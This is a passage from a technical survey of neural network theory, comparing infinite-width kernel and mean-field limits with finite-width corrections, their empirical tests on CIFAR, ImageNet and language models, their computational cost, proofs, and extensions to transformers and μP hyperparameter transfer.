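The ratio of depth to width, L/n, measures the size of the corrections for networks with independent weights in every layer. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence, so the number of steps k plays the role of depth. At infinite width, signals behave as if each step had its own weights.

Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, found the point at which the two kinds of network separate. The simplest case is the linear recurrence h⁽ᵏ⁾ = Wh⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, where the entries of W are independent complex Gaussian numbers of variance 1/n. Complex weights are common in modern linear recurrent models because they conveniently represent oscillations. Let Q be the average of |h⁽ᵏ⁾|²/n over random W, for a random input with Q = 1 at the start. Seleznova derived an exact formula for Q at every n and k. If k = c√n and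 n is large, it becomes

$$Q=\frac{2}{c^2}\sinh\Big(\frac{c^2}{2}\Big).$$

For 10,000 neurons, Q is 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 10 after 300 and about 190 after 400. In a linear network with 400 layers of the same width and independent weights, the average stays at exactly 1, and a typical network's signal size is within 30% of that average.

The difference comes from correlations between steps. With independent weights, a layer is no more likely to amplify a direction because the previous layer did, so the errors add up like a random walk. A recurrence amplifies the same directions at every step. For large n and small c, Q is about 1 + k⁴/(24n²). The correction has no term of order 1/n, but its coefficient grows as the fourth power of the number of steps, so the width alone doesn't determine its size.

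Many practical models also add a new input at every step, as in the linear recurrent unit. If the inputs at different steps are uncorrelated, the signal size is the sum of Q over all steps, which at infinite width equals the number of steps plus one. With 10,000 neurons and 300 steps, the sum is about 660 instead of 301. Gradients flowing backward through a linear recurrence grow in the same way as forward signals. Real Gaussian weights give values at least as large, so the standard choice of variance 1/n becomes unstable for sequences much longer than √n.

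These results describe the network before training, and the exact formula requires a linear recurrence. In simulations with ReLU and LeakyReLU, Seleznova found that recurrent signals grew even faster than in the linear case, while the average signal size in feedforward networks with the same nonlinearities stayed close to 1.

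## How well the theories match trained networks

The most direct tests of the correction formulas used twenty MNIST digits, a single training example or untrained networks. Nobody can evaluate the full formulas for image classifiers and language models, which learn from thousands to billions of examples, so researchers test the theories indirectly. They compare trained networks with exact kernel regression, or train the same architecture at several widths and look for a trend. They also average the predictions of networks with different random initializations, a method called ensembling, to separate the resulting variation from other effects of width.

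### Networks against their own kernels

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared networks with their infinite-width kernels on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, had eight layers, each 512 channels wide. Their last layer either read each image position separately ("flattened") or averaged over all positions ("pooling"). In the basic setting, all networks used the squared loss and a small learning rate.

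In the lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues, a badly conditioned kernel had left the training images unfitted. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by solving the kernel regression exactly, but computing one kernel for the pooling networks took around 1,200 GPU hours.

They used two kernels for each architecture, the NTK and the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The NNGP kernel is the covariance of the outputs of untrained infinite networks, and regression with it corresponds to training only the last layer. The accuracies below are for whitened images, in which neighboring pixels have been partly decorrelated. The last column compares single networks with their kernels in the basic setting, without whitening.

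| Architecture | NTK accuracy | NNGP accuracy | Single trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 59.7% | 59.7% | Worse than the kernels |
| Convolutional, flattened | 69.8% | 69.4% | Worse than the kernels |
| Convolutional, pooling | 83.2% | 83.5% | Better than the kernels |

Ensembling brought the fully connected networks up to the accuracy of their kernels, so the networks' disadvantage came mainly from random differences between initializations. Ensembling also improved the pooling networks, which were already ahead, and their ensembles clearly beat the best kernels. Feature learning probably explains this lead, although the size of the gap depends on the preprocessing. Whitening raised the pooling NTK from 77.6% to 83.2% and brought it within one or two points of the trained networks.

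Ordinary training practices also move networks away from the kernel limit. A large learning rate added one or two points to the accuracy of fully connected and pooling networks. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, added about as much for every architecture. In the flattened networks, weight decay together with early stopping added 10 to 15 points, which made them more accurate than the kernels.

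Any theory that adds one correction to the kernel limit has trouble explaining the pooling networks. Their accuracy rose with width over the range that Lee and colleagues tested, yet the infinitely wide network was less accurate than the finite ones. If training approaches kernel regression at infinite width, the accuracy must fall at some larger width. A single 1/n term has the same sign at every width, so it cannot produce both the rise and the fall.

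### How close ordinary networks are to the kernel limit

Kernel theory also predicts faster optimization, reliable estimates of a model's own uncertainty and better continual learning, in which a network learns new tasks without losing old ones. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) found none of these advantages in wide versions of practical architectures. Known convergence rates suggest that the advantages require networks orders of magnitude wider than they are deep.

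Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, varied the depth instead. Adding a layer to a network changed its prediction error by a different amount than adding the corresponding layer to the NTK. They also found that regression with a Gaussian process kernel that ignores training had almost the same error as NTK regression. This agrees with the 2020 comparison, where the NNGP kernel usually did slightly better than the NTK on image classification. A match in test accuracy between a network and its NTK is therefore weak evidence that the NTK describes how the network trains, because a kernel that ignores the training of the hidden layers can match just as well.

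Both studies concern the limit itself, without corrections. They show that the corrections have a lot to explain, but not whether the corrections succeed.

The NTK measured in a finite network has held up better. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained ReLU networks, then ran kernel regression with each network's NTK from the end of training. The regression had almost exactly the same test error as the network, in both lazy and rich training and at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000. The final kernel thus contains most of what the network learned, but obtaining it requires training the network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the NTK as a useful diagnostic tool and cites work that uses the measured kernel for transfer learning and architecture search.

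### When the random start dominates the error

Atanasov and colleagues mainly studied how much training data it takes before finite width matters. Their networks learned polynomials that depend on a single direction in the input space. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, combining 20 random training sets with 20 random initializations. They measured the onset of what they call the variance-limited regime, which is the number of examples P at which differences between initializations cause half of the test error.

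For three-layer networks, the onset grew only as √n, which is about 32 at a width of 1,000. This is because, for this task, the error of the infinitely wide network falls as 1/P², while the variance from the random initialization stays at about 1/n. The two are equal when P is about √n, and beyond that point more data hardly helps a single network.

On real tasks, the infinite-width error usually decays more slowly, as P^(−β) with β below 2, and the same comparison then puts the onset at P ~ n^(1/β). If constants are ignored, a network of width 1,000 reaches the onset at 1,000 examples for β = 1 and at a million for β = 0.5. The onset comes later on hard tasks because the infinite-width error stays large for longer. For β below 1, however, the estimated onset is at P larger than n, where corrections in P/n are no longer small, so the assumed variance of 1/n is doubtful.

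Lazy networks always did worse than the infinite-width NTK, and averaging 20 of them removed most of the difference. Rich networks could beat that kernel over an intermediate range of training set sizes P, and finite-width effects set in at larger P than for lazy networks. With enough data, rich networks also did worse than the kernel, and averaging helped them too. Similarly, in wide residual networks trained on CIFAR images, rich networks did better than lazy ones, and lazy networks gained more from averaging.

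Averaging the kernels of several lazy networks and then doing one regression reduced the error more than averaging the networks' predictions. As in the expansions above, variation in the kernel between networks also shifts the average prediction, so calculations that correct only for variation in the predictions miss part of the resulting error.

### Feature-learning networks at realistic widths

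The mean-field limit has done better on large tasks. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks under μP at several widths to look for the width above which the loss curves stop changing. They mostly used online training, in which the network does not see the same example twice.

| Data and network | Length of training | Width at which curves nearly agree |
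|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, ResNet-18 | One pass over 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Four passes over about a million images, with heavy random distortion | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, four-layer transformer | One pass over the text | About 4,000 |

These widths are practical ones. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, had a width of 12,288.

Networks of different widths agreed on much more than the loss. They gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test images and masked words. Training changed the distribution of preactivations in a ResNet from Gaussian to non-Gaussian, but the final shape was the same at every large width. The attention matrices of the transformers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, also converged as width increased. On CIFAR-5m, even the jumps in the loss caused by individual batches coincided across widths early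 in training.

This is good evidence that wide networks approach a limit in which they learn features, but weaker evidence for the equations of that limit, because nobody solved them for the ResNets or transformers. Vyas and colleagues instead used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for the infinite one.

On harder tasks the agreement did not last. On ImageNet and Wikitext, networks of different widths followed the same loss curve at first, but then the narrower ones fell behind. GPT-2 models trained on C4, a large collection of web text, behaved the same way. Wider networks stayed on the common curve longer, so the width needed to approximate the infinite network grows with the length of training.

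Random scatter was not the main reason narrow networks did worse. On ImageNet, averaging three networks removed almost all of the variance, but an ensemble of narrow networks was still worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. At narrow widths it was much larger than the variance, and it was larger on harder tasks. The earlier polynomial experiments had found mostly variance, so their explanation of the onset does not carry over directly to ImageNet or language modeling.

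To measure how the loss depends on width late in training, Vyas and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=\frac{C}{n^{\beta}}+D$$

to ImageNet networks after two passes and to Wikitext networks after one. Here β is an exponent in the width, not the exponent for the amount of data used above. The fits explained more than 99% of the variation, and the exponents differed between the tasks and were clearly different from one. Perturbation theory around the mean-field limit requires β = 1 once n is large enough.

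The fit does not refute the perturbation series, because over a limited range of widths a sum of terms in 1/n and 1/n² can look like a single power of n with a different exponent. But if the series holds, these networks are too narrow, or have trained for too long, for its first term alone to be accurate.

### How width changes the speed of training

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the first correction more directly, on CIFAR-10. They trained six-layer ReLU convolutional networks under mean-field scaling with richness γ = 0.2, using eight random initializations per width. Wider networks learned faster and ended with lower errors, and averaging the eight networks at each width did not remove the difference.

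They then fitted the training loss of each ensemble with an exponential, e^(−R_n t), and plotted the rate R_n against 1/n. If the average kernel has a correction of order 1/n, the rate should have one too:

$$R_n\approx R_\infty+\frac{R^{(1)}}{n}.$$

The points lay on a straight line for wide networks. Below a width of about 100 they curved away from it, and a term in 1/n² became noticeable. With only 64 training images the points stayed on the line, which fits the theoretical result that larger training sets increase the higher-order terms.

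When Bordelon and Pehlevan rescaled time by the rate measured at each width, the ensembles' training curves coincided. So in this experiment, finite width mainly slowed the average network's training. Because wider networks trained faster, they varied more between initializations than narrower ones at the same training time, but they varied less at the same training accuracy.

Bordelon and Pehlevan's result is the best evidence that a limit plus one correction can describe a realistic network. It confirms the form of the correction but not its size, because they obtained R∞ and R⁽¹⁾ from measured training curves instead of calculating them from the architecture. The linear rule is still useful because one can extrapolate the training speed of the infinitely wide network from measurements at a few moderate widths.

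Another experiment varied the richness γ in networks of width 64. Larger γ reduced the variance between networks and changed the hidden representations, but training and test accuracy hardly changed. More feature learning does not always improve predictions, at least once a network is out of the lazy regime.

### Does finite width help or harm?

Some of these experiments favor finite networks and others favor infinite ones. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) argued for finite width, because an infinitely wide Bayesian network has a fixed kernel and cannot learn representations. Aitchison showed in a small two-layer example that a flexible finite network does better when the fixed kernel does not suit the data. The other experiments above mostly found that wider is better.

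The disagreement disappears once one specifies the scaling. Under neural tangent scaling, feature learning and random scatter both shrink as the network widens, so for a wide enough network the test error is roughly

$$E_n\approx E_{\text{kernel}}+\frac{v-b}{n},$$

where v is the harm from random differences between networks and b is the benefit of feature learning. Either can be larger. For the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, removing the variance by ensembling only brought the accuracy up to the level of the kernel, so b was small. For the pooling networks, the ensembles went well past the kernel, so b was large. At those widths the formula describes only the competition between the two effects, because higher-order terms also matter. In the flattened networks under neural tangent scaling, accuracy was highest at an intermediate width.

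Under mean-field scaling, the 1/n term mostly hurts performance, so wider networks should usually do better, as they did in Bordelon and Pehlevan's experiments.

Vyas and colleagues compared neural tangent and mean-field scaling in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They matched the scalings so that networks of width 128 trained identically, then widened the networks under each scaling. Under neural tangent scaling, wider networks trained more slowly, had higher test error, and had kernels that were less aligned with the target. Under mean-field scaling, wider networks trained slightly faster, and the loss and kernel converged at much smaller widths. The width-128 network is the same in both cases, so whether it has enough neurons depends on which infinite-width network it is compared with.

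Wider networks usually have lower test error, but repeated training on the same data can reverse this ordering, even under mean-field scaling. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 CIFAR-5m images, half of them mislabeled, some ensembles of narrow networks had lower test error than ensembles of wide ones. Overfitting is probably the cause, and Vyas and colleagues suspect that such reversals happen only when a network sees the same examples more than once. With 200,000 correctly labeled images, test performance converged as width increased, although the training loss did not. On ImageNet, the loss curves of a ConvNeXt model at different widths separated sharply after about five passes over the data.

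### Do the corrections matter at practical widths?

The argument that finite-width corrections hardly matter rests on the mean-field experiments. Loss curves, individual predictions and hidden representations agree at widths that practitioners already use, as do the outlying singular values that Lauditi and colleagues measured in ResNets. In a transformer of width 4,000, a correction of order 1/n is about 0.025% if its coefficient is one. On this argument, anyone who wants to understand how such networks learn could study the infinite-width equations and ignore finite width.

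The limit can be useful even when finite networks have different losses. Lauditi and colleagues point out that learning rates transfer between widths under μP even where the loss varies a lot. Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts broad statistics of training, and accept that it will omit details. By that standard, agreement on learning rates and the general shape of training is a substantial success.

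The main objection is that a small correction to the kernel need not have a small effect on the network. Bordelon and Pehlevan raised it, and Vyas and colleagues took it up to explain the gaps between widths. For one training example with the starting output at zero, the error is

$$y-f(t)=y\,\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^t\Theta_\infty\,ds-\frac1n\int_0^t\Theta^{(1)}\,ds\Big),$$

where Θ∞ is the infinite-width kernel and Θ⁽¹⁾/n is its average correction. The correction accumulates over the whole of training and then enters an exponential. With many examples the exponential becomes a matrix exponential, but the same thing happens.

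Suppose finite width makes the kernel smaller by a constant fraction ε. If the infinite network has reduced its squared loss to a fraction ℓ of the starting value, the finite network has reduced it only to ℓ^(1−ε). Its loss is higher by a factor of ℓ^(−ε), which grows as training proceeds:

| Infinite-width loss, relative to the start | Extra loss if the kernel is 1% smaller | Extra loss if it is 5% smaller |
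|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 12% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 58% |
| 0.00000001 | 20% | 151% |

This amplification affects the ratio of the two losses, but their absolute difference is never more than about 0.37ε times the starting loss when ε is small. The finite network takes 1/(1−ε) times as long to reach any given loss, so a network with a 1% smaller kernel needs about 1% more steps. The CIFAR-10 ensembles of Bordelon and Pehlevan behaved this way, and their curves coincided after time was rescaled.

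Finite width has to affect some directions more than others to explain the growing gaps on harder tasks, where the loss often falls as a power of time. If the loss is proportional to t^(−b), slowing every direction by the same fraction ε multiplies the loss by (1−ε)^(−b). This factor is constant in time and close to one for small ε, so a uniform slowdown cannot make the gap keep growing.

Vyas and colleagues trained three-layer fully connected networks in the lazy regime to learn a quadratic polynomial in five dimensions, and averaged the kernels of many networks at each width. The eigenvalues of the average kernel hardly changed with width, but the eigenvectors did. In narrower networks, more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and those parts of the target take longer to learn. The kernels of trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern.

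A small rotation of the kernel's eigenvectors can greatly increase the loss late in training, even if the eigenvalues don't change. For example, if a kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and a target of length one lies entirely along the first eigenvector, the squared loss is e^(−2t). Rotating the eigenvectors by about 6 degrees puts 1% of the squared target on the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01. This raises the loss at t = 1 by 6%, from 0.135 to 0.144, and the loss at t = 5 by a factor of 200, from 0.000045 to 0.0091. No rescaling of time would make the two loss curves coincide.

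Whether finite-width corrections matter depends on how far training goes as well as on the width. A width of 128 can be enough for a short run on an easy task, which ends before the slow directions contribute much to the loss. Language models train for much longer on harder data, and their designers usually increase the amount of data with model size. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results hold for a fixed training time as the width grows, so the results do not cover this case.

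Language models pose a further difficulty because training changes the whole band of singular values in their weight matrices. Lauditi and colleagues reproduced this in a linear network whose number of outputs grows with its width, and found that the edge of the band still converges when the network is wide enough. Language models may therefore have a limit too, but the number of outputs would grow with the width in that limit.

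## What counts as a tractable solution

Supporters of all three approaches call their results "solvable" or "tractable", but they mean different things by these words. Some mean they can write down a formula. Others mean that a computer can evaluate the result for a useful number of training examples, that they have proved it, or that it covers the architectures people use. The kernel limit comes close to meeting all four standards, but every theory of finite-width training falls short of at least one.

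### Formulas one can write down

All these theories have to deal with an endless chain of equations for the kernel's movement, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the closure problem in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*. Two networks with the same errors and the same kernel can train differently from then on. Existing theories avoid the problem by freezing the kernel, by choosing a limit in which the higher terms vanish or average out, or by tracking more quantities until the equations of one particular model close. Zhang and colleagues instead describe the missing details statistically. They derive that noisy training tends to learn changes in the function fastest when many different parameter settings can produce them, but their theory does not predict the course of a training run.

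Closed equations can differ greatly in how much information they provide. In the kernel limit, they give an explicit formula for the output at any time. In the mean-field limit, they must be solved numerically by repeatedly refining a guess. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (Andreassen and Dyer, 2020) calls its relations a "solvable description" of training, although they give only the powers of the width n with which quantities scale.

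Explicit solutions with a moving kernel are rare. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, found several for models that learn to write a large array of numbers as a sum of simple products. In the simplest case, the model is f = UᵀU, where U is an H-by-p matrix of weights, and the target is the p-by-p identity matrix. Gradient flow on half the squared error gives

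$$\frac{df}{dt}=4\,(f-f^2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\lambda_0e^{4t}}{1-\lambda_0+\lambda_0e^{4t}}$$

for every eigenvalue λ of f. An eigenvalue that starts at 0.01 reaches one half at t = 1.15. The Marchenko–Pastur law supplies the starting eigenvalues for any ratio of H to p, so the formula covers the whole of training.

Yarotsky and colleagues treat harder cases by expanding the loss in powers of time, keeping the terms that dominate for large models, and summing the series. For one fourth-order model, their solution holds only for gradient ascent, which raises the loss.

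### Formulas one can evaluate

The table compares the storage each theory needs for P = 100 training examples and T = 100 time steps, at four bytes per number and without using symmetries.

| Theory | Largest arrays | Memory | Mathematical status | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | P² | 40 kilobytes | Proved | All common layer types |
| Kernel expansion to order 1/n, measured kernels | P⁴ | 400 megabytes | Proved for smooth nonlinearities and very large widths | Fully connected; powers of n also for convolutional networks |
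| Kernel expansion to order 1/n, calculated statistics | Eleven arrays of P⁴ | 4.4 gigabytes | Proved in part, for untrained networks | Fully connected |
| Mean-field limit | P²T² for each kernel and layer | 400 megabytes each | Proved in special cases | Most layer types in principle |
| Mean-field expansion, general propagator | P⁴T⁴ | 40 petabytes | Physics derivation | Fully connected; evaluated only in special cases |
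| Deep linear networks with P, D and n in proportion | A few arrays of T² per layer | 40 kilobytes each | Physics derivation | Linear networks only |

Computing time matters as well as array size. The kernel limit for CIFAR-10 needs only 10 gigabytes for its training matrix, but Lee and colleagues used around 1,200 GPU hours to compute one such kernel for pooling networks. Pooling makes each entry slow to compute because the calculation compares every position in one image with every position in the other, which is about a million pairs for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

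When the statistics are calculated, most of the computation goes into Gaussian averages over up to four preactivations. One hundred inputs form about 4.4 million groups of four, counting groups with repeated inputs. With 20 grid points per variable, one type of average takes about 7 × 10¹¹ function evaluations per layer. Guillen and colleagues found that a naive implementation required a prohibitive amount of computation, and they believe their simplified version is the first program to solve these recursions for several inputs. At order 1/n², the calculation also involves arrays indexed by six inputs, each of which would take 4 terabytes for 100 inputs.

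The propagator is so large because the kernels of a deep network compare activations at two different training times. One kernel therefore has P²T² = 10⁸ entries, and the propagator needs a covariance for every pair of them. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that one generally has to store and invert a matrix of this size. With 10⁸ rows, the inversion takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, or 12 days on a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

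The calculation is easy only when most of these entries are unnecessary. A network with one hidden layer, one training example and one test input has four quantities per time step, so 100 steps give a matrix with only 160,000 entries. Deep linear networks trained on orthogonal inputs are also manageable, because all directions other than the target direction behave alike.

We can compare these computing requirements with those of training the networks. A network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 2.1 million weights, which take up 8.4 megabytes. Training 1,000 such networks for 100 steps on 100 examples takes about 10¹⁴ operations, or 13 seconds on a GPU that performs 10¹³ per second. The 1,000 runs give the variance of the predictions to within about 5%, and storing every output at every step takes 40 megabytes. For a single network, one part of the measured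 kernel O₄ consists of dot products between 10,000 vectors, one for each pair of examples, with 2.1 million entries each. Computing them directly takes more operations than training all 1,000 networks, although a program that exploits the network's layers could do it faster.

Training networks is a less efficient way to measure the shift of the average prediction. If the shift is 1/n and the standard deviation between networks is 1/√n, then at width n = 1,000 the average of 1,000 networks has a random error as large as the shift. Measuring the shift to within 10% takes 100,000 networks, or about 20 minutes on the same GPU. That is practical for a small network but not for a large one. A calculated coefficient also applies to every width, while an ensemble measures the shift at only one.

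For 100 examples, evaluating the corrections usually saves no computing time over training the network. For datasets of practical size, the order-1/n arrays don't fit in any computer's memory, but the network can still be trained.

### What has been proved

Theorems about the kernel limit cover both initialization and training. Proofs about finite-width corrections mostly concern untrained networks or bound the size of a term without giving its value.

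The counting rule of Dyer and Gur-Ari was first a conjecture, proved only in special cases. Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations*, proved it for deep networks with polynomial nonlinearities. In their proof, a pair of summed parameter derivatives has the same effect as pairing two random weights in an average, so derivatives restrict the possible pairings without adding powers of n.

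Aitken and Gur-Ari extend the result to functions such as tanh by truncating the Taylor series, but this does not prove the rule for tanh itself. The series converges only between −π/2 and π/2, and about 12% of preactivations with variance one lie outside that range. Adding more terms makes the approximation worse for those neurons.

The rule also leaves out the coefficient, which can be large. For a network with one hidden layer, the nonlinearity σ(z) = z² and an input of 1, Aitken and Gur-Ari calculate that the average fourth power of the output is exactly 27 + 288/n. The rule implies only that this average stays of order one, but at n = 100 the average is 11% above its infinite-width value.

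*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) proves the order in 1/n of every joint cumulant of the preactivations and their derivatives with respect to the inputs. The theorem covers nearly all nonlinearities in use, under a mild condition for those with kinks. It holds at fixed depth, because the constants in its bounds can grow with the number of layers. Hanin also proved exact leading-order recursions for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants with a single input, but knows of no efficient way to compute the coefficients for higher cumulants.

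None of this proves the formula for the trained prediction in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. Hanin, who worked on the book with Roberts and Yaida, writes that many of its results "go far beyond what we are currently capable of doing mathematically." These include the statistics of the moving kernel and its effect on the trained output. Guillen and colleagues prove that their diagram rules reproduce the book's recursions, which doesn't replace a rigorous derivation of training. The closest proof is Huang and Yau's, whose truncated hierarchy follows a network through training but needs very large widths to reach the end.

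The propagator is even less rigorously established. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, a rigorous version would need additional assumptions just to make the expansion well defined. The evidence for the propagator comes from simulations, which closely match the predicted variances in the cases Bordelon and Pehlevan could solve.

### Beyond fully connected networks

The power counting extends easily to convolutions. In linear networks, Andreassen and Dyer handle skip connections by writing the network as a sum of two networks without the connection, one of them shallower. A network with global average pooling over an 8-by-8 grid is likewise an average of 64 networks without pooling. The number of terms does not depend on n, so the sum obeys the same bound as each term. The coefficients change, and the argument does not determine them. Guillen and colleagues derived their rules only for fully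 connected networks but see no conceptual obstacle to treating other architectures.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to analyze. Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, calculated the typical sizes of signals and squared gradients in each block of an untrained transformer. They used these to derive how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width, both for plain gradient descent and for AdamW, the most common optimizer in practice. They also tested several scalings on image classification and on filling in missing stretches of text. The paper keeps only the leading order at large width and leaves out the finite-width analysis, which they estimated would quadruple its length.

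Later results show that the leading order can be more complicated than in a fully connected network. In an attention layer, each token (a piece of text or an image patch) receives a weighted average of signals from other tokens. The weights depend on dot products between the tokens' query and key vectors. Each dot product is a sum over many channels divided by the square root of their number, so it remains random at any layer width. The outputs of one attention head share the same random weights, so they are not independent.

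*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) derives the infinite-width distribution for a fixed number of heads, which is Gaussian only conditional on the random attention weights. *Neural Network Quantum Field Theory from Transformer Architectures* (2026) also finds a non-Gaussian distribution for a single head and recovers a Gaussian only with many heads.

For one attention head and two tokens with orthogonal signals, with weights scaled so that queries, keys and values have variance one, the attention weights are p and 1 − p, where ln(p/(1 − p)) is Gaussian with variance 2. Given p, each output is Gaussian with variance proportional to p² + (1 − p)². Across initializations, this variance has a relative variance of about 0.04 at any width. For a linear layer of width n the relative variance is 2/n, so a single attention head departs from Gaussian behavior about as much as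 a linear layer of 50 neurons. With H heads, the relative variance is about 0.04/H.

An expansion for transformers has to track the number of heads as well as the width. If the number of heads stays fixed, the expansion no longer starts from a Gaussian limit, and the formulas for fully connected networks do not carry over directly. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) studies how signals pass through deep stacks of attention layers, but only in the forward direction, so it does not describe training.

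### Explaining how training scales

Defenders can reply that these theories were never meant to replace training. Simon and colleagues want a theory to reduce the need for tuning, and they cite the transfer of settings from small models to large ones as a benefit theory already provides.

The best-known case is μP, under which the best training settings hardly change with width. In 2021, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used it to choose the learning rate and other settings for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for the settings on models with only 40 million parameters, then used them directly in the large model. That model outperformed the published version, and the search took about 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

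This success supports the infinite-width limit and the counting of powers of n more than it supports the corrections. Transferring a learning rate requires knowing which power of n it should scale with, but not the eleven tensors or the propagator. Dinan and colleagues left out the finite-width analysis partly for this reason, though they expect it to help in deciding how to increase a transformer's depth, width and other dimensions together.

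The corrections also affect how small the test model can be. Suppose the best learning rate at width n differs from its infinite-width value by a fraction c/n, with c = 10. The learning rate tuned on a test model is then 16% off at width 64 and 4% off at width 256. Although nobody can calculate c for a transformer, it can be estimated by tuning models at two or three small widths and fitting a straight line in 1/n, as Bordelon and Pehlevan did for the training speed of their CIFAR-10 networks.
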